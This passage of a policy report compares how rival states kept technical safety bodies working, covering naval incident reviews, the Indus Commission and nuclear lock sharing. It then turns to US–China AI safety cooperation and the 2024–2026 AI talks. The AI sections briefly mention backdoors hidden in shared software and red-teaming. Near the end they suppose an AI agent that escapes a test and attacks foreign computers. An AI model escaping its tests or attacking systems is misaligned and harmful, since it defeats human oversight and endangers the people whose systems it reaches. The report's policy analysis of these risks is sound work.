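The two ministries did not agree on detailed rules for encounters between ships until 2014, and for aircraft until 2015, which gave the officers something to review. But they still disagree in their meetings about whether American forces should be there. According to Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*, the Chinese navy said after the November 2025 talks that both sides had discussed "typical cases" of encounters to help crews act more safely. The same statement criticised American freedom-of-navigation operations, which are voyages that challenge what Washington considers excessive claims to the sea. The Chinese account of the May 2026 session, in Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026), also combined a safety review with a protest against American operations,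 this time including reconnaissance.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reported no such protest after the November session in Shanghai, which took place the same week Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Chinese navy may have left out the protest because of the summit, so the milder tone does not show that the officers had settled anything.

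China has suspended its maritime safety talks with the United States when it wanted to punish Washington over Taiwan. It broke off military contacts in early 2010 after an American arms sale to the island, and the maritime talks resumed that October. After Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022, Beijing cancelled the maritime talks and two other sets of defence talks. The maritime talks resumed in April 2024, and the two countries have held them twice a year since, including in April 2025, while they were raising tariffs on each other's goods. Beijing seems to treat trade disputes, unlike disputes over Taiwan, as a reason to keep the safety talks going.

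The 20-month gap in the meetings is a rough test of whether they matter. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had carried out more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes in two years, more than in the previous decade. The rise began in the autumn of 2021, when the talks were still running. American commanders reported a sharp fall after Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, five months before the officers met again. The timing suggests that Xi, or commanders following his lead, changed the pilots' behaviour, and that the officers' talks may have helped to sustain the change but cannot have started it.

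### Why one agreement took root and the other struggled

Scholars often begin by contrasting the Soviet and Chinese navies. By 1972 the Soviet fleet operated around the world, so its admirals wanted the same freedom to sail as American admirals, and both had captains who might get into trouble far from home. A scholarly article summarised in UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that China is a different case and opposes an agreement on the Soviet model. It describes China's conduct in the South China Sea as a record of broken promises and intimidation. It also warns against casting relations with China in Cold War terms and argues that the international collision rules are enough.

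Beijing also has a geographic reason to hold back. American ships and planes patrol near China's coast, while Chinese patrols seldom come near the American mainland. Detailed rules for safe encounters make such patrols easier, and a country that objects to the patrols may prefer that American commanders worry a little about each one. Lehman's story depends on each side having complaints that the other could fix by flying or steering differently, but much of what China complains about would end only if the Americans stayed away.

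The agreements also differ in the rules and channels available to delegates. From the first review in 1973, American and Soviet officers could check each incident against agreed rules, and complaints went from one navy to the other. American and Chinese officers discussed safety for 16 years without shared rules, under ministries that were also arguing about Taiwan. Chinese coast guard ships and fishing militias add to the difficulty because they are involved in many of the encounters in disputed waters, and a navy cannot easily answer for them.

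These explanations best fit the period up to about 2021. By November 2026, the American–Chinese talks appeared to be the more active. They had met six times since restarting, and a separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington that month, while no one had confirmed an American–Russian naval review for more than five years. Even an agreement that became established under Brezhnev and Reagan could decline, and a weaker one has continued when both leaders wanted it to.

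### A cyber group and a warning centre

The United States and China set up a working group on cyber security in 2013. It first met that July, a month after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed how widely the United States spied on foreign networks. The Americans wanted China to stop stealing companies' secrets, and the Chinese could respond by pointing to Snowden's documents. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking into American companies, and Beijing suspended the group the same day.

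In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. They also replaced the suspended group with a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime. FireEye, an American security company, later reported that intrusions by Chinese hackers had begun to fall in mid-2014, when the two sides were holding no cyber talks. The criminal charges, or Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, may therefore have done more to reduce intrusions than the group could have.

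Unlike the cyber group, which did meet, the Joint Data Exchange Center never opened. It was meant to help prevent an accidental nuclear war. In January 1995, Russian officers briefly feared that a Norwegian research rocket was an American missile. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers sat together at a base in Colorado and watched for missile launches, in case the date change made warning computers fail. In June 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open the permanent center in Moscow. Officers from both countries would have seen launch data in the same room and could have asked each other about anything strange.

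Officials then argued over whether Russia could tax the equipment and who would pay if something went wrong. Later presidents endorsed the idea again, but nothing came of it. The sceptics' account of rivalry does not explain this failure well, because the project stalled when relations were fairly good and both governments said they wanted it. Ministries with other priorities let a small legal problem drag on until the politics had changed, though the presidents could have settled it quickly if they had cared enough.

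### Six decades on the Indus

The Permanent Indus Commission had a firmer foundation than any of these bodies. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 requires it to meet every year and report to both governments. Each side must send the other its daily river measurements every month. Pakistan is also entitled to a general inspection tour of the western rivers every five years and a prompt visit to any particular works on request, according to a summary of its rights in the arbitration papers. Any question about the treaty goes to the two commissioners first, according to FAOLEX, the legal database of the UN's food agency.

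Neither India nor Pakistan abandoned the Indus Waters Treaty during their wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999. India's Ministry of Water Resources, in an undated count, reported that the Permanent Indus Commission had held 110 meetings and made 117 tours. After gunmen killed Indian soldiers at Uri in 2016, India postponed a meeting but sent its delegation to Islamabad the following March.

The commission was less successful when one country wanted to build something that the other thought dangerous. The two governments settled the Salal dam dispute themselves in 1978, and a neutral expert decided the Baglihar dam dispute in 2007. India shelved the Tulbul project, a barrage on the river Jhelum, in 1987 after Pakistan objected, and the two sides never agreed about it. Like the Standing Consultative Commission, this commission handled data and routine questions well and passed harder ones upwards.

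The commissioners stopped meeting well before India held the treaty in abeyance. They last met in May 2022, according to the Pakistani commissioner's account in Peoples' Review, which also says that monthly data from India was outstanding after August 2023. After the World Bank made two appointments in the Ratle dispute in October 2022, India gave notice that it wanted to change the treaty. The commission had not met for almost three years when gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025.

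India's public statement the next day mentioned only terrorism. The formal letter that followed also cited changes in population and the need to develop clean energy faster, according to the Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025). India's interest in hydropower concerned the river itself, so the attack cannot be the whole reason for its decision. The attack may have given India an opportunity to leave an arrangement it had already found too restrictive.

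India asked for the neutral expert but no longer takes part in his work, and it did not attend the court's hearing in April 2026. The expert has continued without India and adopted terms for a modelling exercise this summer. Ranjan, in *India and Pakistan's water treaty was active for more than six decades*, expects the expert's decision by July 2027.

India still sends Pakistan some river data, but through its high commission in Islamabad, because using the treaty's joint commission would imply that the treaty was working, according to The Indian Express' *India rejected Indus Waters Treaty ruling. Why it still helps Pakistan*. This is hard to reconcile with the Pakistani commissioner's complaint about missing records, unless India is sending flood warnings and similar notices rather than the monthly figures the treaty requires.

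Pakistan has lost the most at the Indian dams. Outlook India's *India-Pakistan Water Row* explains that within days of the decision, Indian operators began flushing silt out of reservoirs on the Chenab and the Jhelum's tributaries, which required advance notice under the treaty. India has also revived Tulbul and is building faster on the Chenab. It cannot yet store or divert much of the water, and building the works to do so will take years. Pakistan therefore still receives the rivers but has less warning of what is coming down them. On 22 November 2026, a Pakistani minister visiting New Delhi said that India had never invited him to talks and asked how the two sides could discuss anything "without a mechanism", IANS's *Pak Minister deflects questions on his Indus Waters Treaty remarks* (2026) reported.

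### Do river commissions reduce disputes in general?

Aaron Wolf, Shira Yoffe and Mark Giordano studied 1,831 dealings between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. About two thirds were cooperative, and only 37 involved violence, 30 of them between Israel and its neighbours. They found that lack of water was a poor predictor of conflict, which was most likely where something changed quickly, such as one country building a large dam, and no treaty or commission existed to manage the change.

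The political scientists Jaroslav Tir and Douglas Stinnett studied pairs of countries that share rivers, mostly in the second half of the twentieth century. They rated each river treaty on whether it provided for monitoring, dispute settlement, enforcement and an international organisation such as a commission. They found that scarce water raised the risk of a military clash, and that treaties with more of these features offset that risk. Sara McLaughlin Mitchell and Neda Zawahri examined disputes over rivers in the Americas, western Europe and the Middle East between 1900 and 2001. They found that provisions for exchanging information and for enforcement did the most to stop disputes from becoming military clashes.

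These results suggest that institutions help, but they do not isolate the effect of a commission, which usually comes with a treaty and often with money. A bigger problem is that countries that already get along are more likely to create a commission, and they would have had fewer clashes even without one. The bias can also run the other way if governments create commissions where they expect the worst trouble. India and Pakistan signed their treaty only after years of World Bank mediation and an offer of large sums for new canals and dams, which few other rivals have received.

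Researchers can control for wealth, alliances and past wars, but not for how much two governments wanted to cooperate. Violence over water is so rare that a few cases, most of them in one region, strongly influence the results. In a dataset that records whether a treaty is in force, the Indus Commission would have counted as working in 2024, although it had not met for two years.

### What kept the bodies meeting

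| Body | Crisis | What the governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea reviews | Afghanistan, 1979–80 | Met on schedule, with fewer social events |
| Incidents at Sea reviews | Ukraine, from 2022 | No confirmed review |
| US–China maritime talks | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | China stopped them for 20 months |
| US–China cyber group | Criminal charges, 2014 | China suspended it the same day |
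| Joint Data Exchange Center | None at first | Never opened |
| Permanent Indus Commission | Wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999 | The treaty stayed in force |
| Permanent Indus Commission | Treaty dispute from 2022; Pahalgam attack, 2025 | Meetings stopped, then India held the treaty in abeyance |

Agreed rules seem to help, since the bodies that had them from the start lasted longest. The rules gave delegates work to do even when relations between their governments were hostile. A direct channel between the people who operate the ships also helps, because fewer officials have to approve each contact. Neither feature kept the Indus Commission working, though its rules were the most detailed.

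More of the cases are explained by how much the government most tempted to leave would lose by leaving. In 1980 the Americans had eight complaints and feared having to renegotiate the agreement, and their sailors were as likely to die in a collision as Soviet ones. India sits upstream and sends more useful data than it receives, so it could stop the exchange without losing much immediately. In 2022 Beijing could make a point about Taiwan by cancelling a meeting that mattered more to Washington. When one side depends on a body much more than the other, the less dependent side can use it as leverage in other disputes, however technical the agenda.

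India was also upstream during the Indus Commission's first six decades, so its position alone doesn't explain why the commission survived them. The treaty had given India full use of the three eastern rivers, and the World Bank and other lenders paid for much of the construction. By the 2020s India had long since received those benefits, while the limits on its dams were becoming more expensive. A joint body that survives its first crises may be at greater risk decades later, once one member has received what it joined for.

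Seven episodes are too few to separate these causes, and the subject a body deals with may affect both how it is designed and whether it survives. Sailors on both sides fear collisions, so their governments found it easy to agree on rules and keep meeting. Both would have been difficult for governments that spy on each other's networks.

A body that keeps meeting is not always useful. The naval reviews of the early 1980s changed what pilots and captains did during some of the worst years of the Cold War, which is the best evidence that a technical body can reduce a danger while the rivalry continues. The 2016 review took place on time but apparently changed very little. The Indus commissioners' data and inspections remained valuable to Pakistan long after the commissioners had stopped settling disputes over dams, as the loss of advance notice has since shown.

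## Does sharing safety methods help the rival more than it protects?

Experts who discuss how to prevent accidents with nuclear weapons or AI systems may have to reveal a lot about the technology, and the rival can use some of that information to make its own systems more effective as well as safer. By contrast, naval officers who agree not to aim guns at passing ships reveal almost nothing about the guns.

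Suppose a country keeps ten nuclear warheads ready to launch. It would like more, but it fears an accident or a launch by a rogue officer. A rival then teaches it to make locks that cut the yearly risk from each ready warhead by 80%. If the country still keeps ten ready, everyone is much safer. But it could now keep 50 ready with the same total risk as before, and the rival would then face five times as many warheads that could launch at short notice.

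A method that stops a drone from mistaking a bus for a tank saves civilians, but it also gives commanders a reason to send out more drones. The country that explains the method may give away details of its own systems, and the country that learns it may pass it on to others. Governments that worry about relative gains will give these drawbacks a lot of weight, but they are much more serious for some methods than for others.

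### Why some methods are easier to pass on

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology (devices and methods that prevent accidents, theft and unauthorised use). The cases are the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia after 1991, China in the 1990s and Pakistan after its nuclear tests of 1998. In each case American officials had some reason to want the other country's weapons to be safer, yet the four countries received very different help. Ding traced how officials and scientists reached each decision to find out what besides motive could explain the difference.

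His explanation is that technologies differ in complexity. An expert can describe a simple device in a speech or a short paper well enough for a competent engineer elsewhere to build a version of it. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. To pass it on, experts from the two countries have to work side by side, handle equipment and answer detailed questions, which makes them much more likely to reveal secrets. A government will usually allow this only if its experts already know their counterparts well enough to judge what they want and what is safe to tell them.

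On this account, rivals with little contact can share simple safety technology, but sharing complex technology takes years of prior contact. A government that cuts off scientific exchanges when relations are bad may later have no safe way to help its rival when it wants to.

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from other factors. The locks became more complicated over the same decades in which the politics changed, and Russia, China and Pakistan differed in much more than their scientists' contacts with Americans. Ding's argument is most convincing as an explanation of what makes sharing possible, and is less useful for deciding whether sharing was wise.

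### The locks and what Washington told Moscow

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a crew from arming a nuclear weapon until they receive a code from higher authority. The idea gained support after members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe in 1960 and saw allied pilots sitting in planes armed with American bombs, guarded by a lone American soldier. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was on the tour and pressed for the locks. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe.

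Washington wanted Moscow to have similar locks, because a Soviet officer who launched without orders could start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's senior lawyer, described the locks at a public conference in Michigan. According to Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on Ding, the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. They say it could do so because both sides saw the benefit and the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets.

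Later locks would have been harder to share because engineers placed them deep inside the warhead, linked them to its arming circuits and made them disable the weapon after several wrong codes. An engineer would have had to explain how the warhead works to explain why a thief could not bypass such a lock.

The early disclosure did the United States very little harm, but how much it helped is harder to judge, since Soviet leaders already kept tight control of their warheads and might have developed locks anyway.

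Twenty years later, Chinese specialists asked for help with the locks. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, relates that they asked Agnew, who had by then left government service, during his 1982 visit to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He was the first Westerner to go there. Agnew took the request to Washington, but the Energy Department refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. He thought the refusal very short-sighted.

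The legal reason, at least as Agnew reported it, looks weak. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but China is one of the five states it recognizes as having them. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle.

Agnew also brought home rock samples from the test site, with Chinese permission. Los Alamos analysed them to learn how well the ground there carried the shock of an explosion, which American seismologists needed to know to estimate the size of Chinese tests from a distance. Each side can therefore learn about the other's weapons through contact over safety.

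### Russian laboratories after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, American officials feared that unpaid Russian guards and scientists might sell nuclear material or their own skills. Congress funded the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help Russia and other former Soviet states secure or destroy their weapons. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited Russia's weapons laboratories in 1992, and the two countries' laboratories then began to work together directly.

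Some of the help the United States gave was simple, such as armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit and equipment to make railway wagons safer. Neither required an American to know what was inside a Russian warhead. Other work was more delicate, such as installing fences, sensors and accounting systems at sites that held plutonium. From December 1994, an agreement between the two governments also allowed their experts to exchange information about warhead safety.

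The laboratories had a head start because some of the same people had measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. Hecker adds that the Americans and Russians worked as peers. Both had tested hundreds of weapons, so neither had much to learn from the other about building one.

American critics complained in the 1990s that nuclear security aid to Russia left Moscow more money for new weapons, and that some of the scientists it supported were still designing them. These are real drawbacks, but a stolen Russian warhead would have threatened American cities as much as Russian ones. No theft has been confirmed, though nobody can prove that the aid prevented one.

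The cooperation ended for political reasons, not because either side had discovered that a safety project was leaking weapons secrets. As Russia's economy recovered, its government grew to resent the aid and the access that came with it, and it let the main agreement expire in 2013. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Energy Department restricted contacts with Russian laboratories, and Russia told the United States that it would end most joint work on securing Russian nuclear sites. In October 2016, Russia suspended an agreement on nuclear research.

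### The Chinese weapons laboratories

Hecker wanted a similar programme with China. On a visit in March 1994 he found safety and security practices at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing "lax or non-existent". He and his colleagues also concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on making warheads reliable and relied on strict handling for safety. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear blast if the explosive around the core goes off by accident at a single point. They also seemed to lack explosives that resist fire and shock.

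To fix these defects, an American expert would have to discuss how a warhead's explosive and core fit together, which is the most secret part of the design. A device that only locks the weapon is much easier to discuss.

The Chinese side was interested. That October, after visiting the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, Hecker recommended cooperation in four areas: basic science, converting military work to civilian use, control of nuclear materials, and weapon safety. Officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's links with the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department approved cooperation only on nonproliferation and on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. A group from six agencies and White House offices supervised the work.

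This line was sensible in one respect, because a better way to weigh and record plutonium makes theft harder to hide but does not make a bomb more powerful. The programme's high point was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where American and Chinese specialists showed officials how to combine such methods. But the narrow programme ran largely through civilian institutes, and Hecker regrets that the Americans lost their ties to China's weapons scientists, whose materials and warheads worried the Americans most.

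Events during the October visit support Washington's caution. On 7 October 1994, in the week that Hecker's delegation spent with the academy, China exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur without the visitors' knowledge. Their hosts had told them that China needed a few more tests to improve safety. Hecker now cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that this test demonstrated principles for a more advanced type of warhead, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. The hosts' explanation was partly true, since China said its last test, in July 1996, had demonstrated the safer explosives. But the same short series of tests also made Chinese warheads smaller and lighter, so help with warhead safety would have gone to the people doing all of this work.

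Hecker thinks Chinese scientists were less interested in American secrets than in how American laboratories worked, such as how they tied experiments to computer models and attracted good researchers. He says this in reply to people who believe China simply stole its way to a modern arsenal. But learning how to run a good laboratory also helps a rival, and a security officer would miss this because such knowledge is not classified. The academy later rebuilt itself along American lines, but it did most of this after the exchanges had ended, using published work and scientists trained in the West, so the exchanges were not essential to it.

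### The Cox Report and its critics

In June 1998 the House of Representatives created a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American companies had helped China's missile programme when they used Chinese rockets to launch satellites. That October the committee widened its inquiry to espionage at the nuclear weapons laboratories, according to *The Cox Committee Report* from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University.

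The main nuclear evidence in the House Select Committee's *Cox Report* (1999) came from a Chinese informant who approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995. His documents showed that China had details of several American warheads, including the W-88, which American submarines carry. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. According to an introduction to the report, the committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved it unanimously. The public version appeared in May 1999.

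By then *The New York Times* had reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and the laboratory had dismissed a Chinese American scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him for his long detention. Hecker thinks Lee's breaches of security were serious and that the charge understated them.

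In an assessment for CISAC, four specialists, including Johnston and the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, found the report's language inflammatory and some of its allegations poorly supported. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky separately objected that the committee had listed losses without trying to weigh them against what the United States gained from cooperation. He had worked closely with Chinese physicists for years, so he had a stake in the exchanges, but his objection is fair because counting only losses will always make cooperation look like a mistake.

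Another of the four, Lewis Franklin, made the missing comparison of gains and losses for rockets. American satellite companies had helped make Chinese launchers more reliable, and the committee feared that the same improvements would help Chinese missiles. In the Los Angeles Times' *The China Spy Scandal That Never Was*, Franklin replied that the launchers mostly carried American-built satellites and had helped American firms dominate the Asian market. His comparison is also incomplete, because he weighs a commercial gain against a military loss without estimating the loss. Two of the companies later paid fines of $14 million and $32 million over the affair.

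The most balanced account came from a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence. It agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and had seen no effect yet on China's deployed missiles. It also advised the government to assess the value of laboratory contacts before giving them up.

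None of this shows that the joint projects were to blame. They began in 1997, two years after the informant came forward, and any spies at the laboratories would not have needed a programme on plutonium accounting. It was reasonable to ask about visits by Chinese scientists, which went back to the 1970s. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee recommended an assessment of breaches since the late 1970s and a review of the risks of scientific exchanges.

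The cooperation stopped anyway. American officials discouraged contact, and China broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories. When the Bush administration tried to revive the cooperation, General Qian Shaojun, who was responsible for China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter that called the earlier work legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". Hecker says the scandal had also humiliated the Chinese scientists, whose own families suspected that their achievements were copied.

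Work with China's civilian institutes resumed. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at eight sites that held radioactive material, and they later built a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Official cooperation has since lapsed again, according to NTI (2026), an American foundation that held unofficial talks with Chinese experts at the centre in July.

Hecker's research in Russian publications showed that Russian and Chinese weapons institutes had worked together since 1992 and still did in 2020, mostly on science relevant to weapons rather than on guarding material or preventing smuggling. Los Alamos scientists suspected as early as 1994 that Russia had helped China with the locks Washington refused to discuss. If so, the refusal did not keep the technology from China, and the Americans lost a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

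### Help for Pakistan

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani warhead. American newspapers reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision equipment, fences and training.

The administration decided not to share the American locks with Pakistan. Pakistan does not count as a nuclear weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the legal objection was much stronger than it had been for China. Some officials also feared that a lock would reveal too much about American warheads. Supporters of sharing replied that preventing the theft of a bomb mattered more than protecting a lock's design, and that Washington could supply an older type of lock.

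Another objection was that sharing locks could make Pakistan's weapons quicker to use. Pakistan was believed to keep its warheads apart from their missiles and planes, which made theft or a hasty launch harder. With good locks, it could disperse complete weapons in a crisis with India. Help that Washington meant only to prevent theft would then make Pakistan more dangerous to India.

Pakistan, which would have received the technology, had as much reason to hesitate as the United States, which would have supplied it. Pakistani officers suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon, and that American advisers would learn where the weapons were. Pakistan said that it had developed code locks itself.

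### The same choice in AI safety research

Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of rival states doing technical research on AI safety together. The research might make the most advanced AI more powerful everywhere. It might help the rival catch up. It might expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid. Or the rival might use the joint work to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

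The first two dangers are hard to avoid with AI because a safety method often improves the product as well, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful text and also more useful.

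Bucknall and colleagues then apply the four dangers to four areas of research, and judge two of them easier for rivals to share.

| Area | What it involves | Judgement | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model | Easier | Experts check what a country has already stated, so they need not reveal much that is new |
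| Protocols | Agreed procedures, such as when to report an incident | Easier | Experts mostly write down what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and research software | Harder | A rival could use it for almost any AI work, or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how safe it is | Harder | Techniques that bring out a model's dangerous abilities can also improve it, and joint tests may need access to the model |

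These judgements describe typical work in each area, and there are important exceptions. Inspectors who verify the number of chips in a data centre may see how its owner protects it, and a rival that helps to design the checking device may build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. The Trilateral Initiative designed a yes-or-no display for plutonium to limit what inspectors would learn. By contrast, sharing some evaluations, such as a test for biased answers, would give away little.

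The ranking covers only the risks of sharing. Bucknall and colleagues say they did not set out to measure the benefits, so the question Panofsky put to the Cox committee remains open. The safest areas may also offer the least protection. If a protocol only records what both sides already know, neither learns a new way to prevent an accident. It can still help in an emergency, when two governments need to mean the same thing by "incident", but signing it will not help a rival detect a dangerous model if its laboratory could not already do so.

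RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the case of the nuclear locks that Washington may again want to make a competitor safer for America's own sake, but must avoid advancing Chinese AI in the process. RAND therefore suggests it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting. This agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols but would apparently rule out joint work on verification. RAND also concludes from the locks that experts who have dealt with each other find it easier to cooperate later. This conflicts with its advice to avoid technical matters, since officials who discuss only protocols and reporting will not build the kind of relationship that Ding thinks complex technology requires.

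### What to say about testing a model

The current talks may begin with the more difficult work. In May, Singer (2026) proposed in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the two governments start by discussing how to test models for the most extreme risks, for example by comparing how best to organise red teaming.

Singer says neither side should explain how it tries to prompt a model into disclosing sensitive data, or share the specialised knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology, where it could increase the danger. He wants the American government to work closely with the leading companies so that officials do not give away trade or security secrets by mistake, but to remember that the companies have their own interests.

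The limits are sound but may be hard to apply in a meeting, because in AI one sentence can be both a testing method and an improvement. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks. Testers valued it because it showed what a model could do at its best, and developers later built it into some of their products. An official who heard it described as a tip for testers might have seen no reason to withhold it. The distinction was usually clearer with nuclear weapons, where a specialist could tell a lock from a warhead design.

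However, the safety methods either side could give away are becoming less valuable. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called its results similar to his company's. If Chinese testers can already find the same dangers, Washington loses little by comparing methods with them. It also gains less by teaching them, and the main benefit becomes knowing that Beijing sees the same risk.

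Singer rejects any deal in which Washington relaxes its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Supplying chips carries a different risk from sharing safety methods, because chips would help China build more powerful models whatever it did about safety, whereas advice on organising a red team would mainly help it find faults in its models.

### When sharing is worth its cost

Before sharing a safety method, a government can ask whether it would still be better off if the rival used the method as aggressively as possible. To answer, it has to weigh the harm to its own people from the accidents, theft or unauthorised use that the method would prevent against the strength the rival would gain beyond what it could soon get by itself or from someone else.

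Offering the Soviet Union early locks for its nuclear weapons clearly protected more than it helped the rival. A rogue Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, and simple locks gave the Soviet Union little that it could not have built alone. The same is true of methods for guarding and counting plutonium, since terrorists could use stolen material anywhere and a well-kept inventory does not make a bomb more powerful. Help with the inner design of Chinese warheads probably aids the rival more than it protects, because the same knowledge could make the warheads smaller. Locks for Pakistan are the closest case, and a reasonable official could decide either way, depending on how likely he thought a theft was and whether he expected Pakistan to disperse its weapons.

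In AI, delegates can share a report that an agent has escaped from a test and is attacking foreign computers, as long as they leave out how to build the agent. They can also share a general account of how a laboratory decides that a model is too dangerous to release. They should not share the exact prompts and data that bring out a model's ability to design germs, because the rival could use them to make a more dangerous model. Much of the practical work will fall between these examples, and delegates will often need someone with technical knowledge and access to secrets to decide before the meeting what they may say.

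## Can AI risks be handled as technical matters?

So far, mostly diplomats and economic officials have led the official talks on AI between the United States and China. Unless the two governments send specialists to discuss testing, their delegates will not have to decide what to reveal about it.

### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer thinks each side expected a different conversation. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Diplomats and security officials led both delegations, so the American specialists had little authority and few Chinese counterparts.

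Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter post, credits the Geneva talks with producing this affirmation, but Singer says the talks made no meaningful progress.

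The Lima statement is also limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues overstate it when they write that the presidents agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems as well. It would not rule out a program that sorts satellite data for the officers who advise a president. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks a total ban on AI in command systems is unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

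The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to start a dialogue. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, and said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. The Chinese account was broader. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should promote AI development and improve its governance. Specialists could work on the problem Bessent described, but Guo's description could cover almost any subject, including China's complaint that American controls hold back its industry. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, found a similar gap in the two governments' accounts of the whole summit, since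 both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that he would lead the American delegation and that the governments had not yet settled the dates, participants or agenda. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. Asia Times also expected intellectual property protection to be high on the September summit's agenda.

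On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as consultations on economic and trade issues and says in one sentence that the teams also discussed AI. American accounts gave AI more weight. Berkowitz reported that Bessent focused on setting up the incident channel. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats.

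The U.S. and Chinese announcements after the Washington summit were almost identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, under which the two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", and China's State Council said "in November". The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept the term AI. Neither passage specifies who would attend or which subjects they could not discuss. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, did set one limit, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

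Bessent gave the fullest description of the agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about how far the systems differ.

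Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, and on 19 November Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), but he also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

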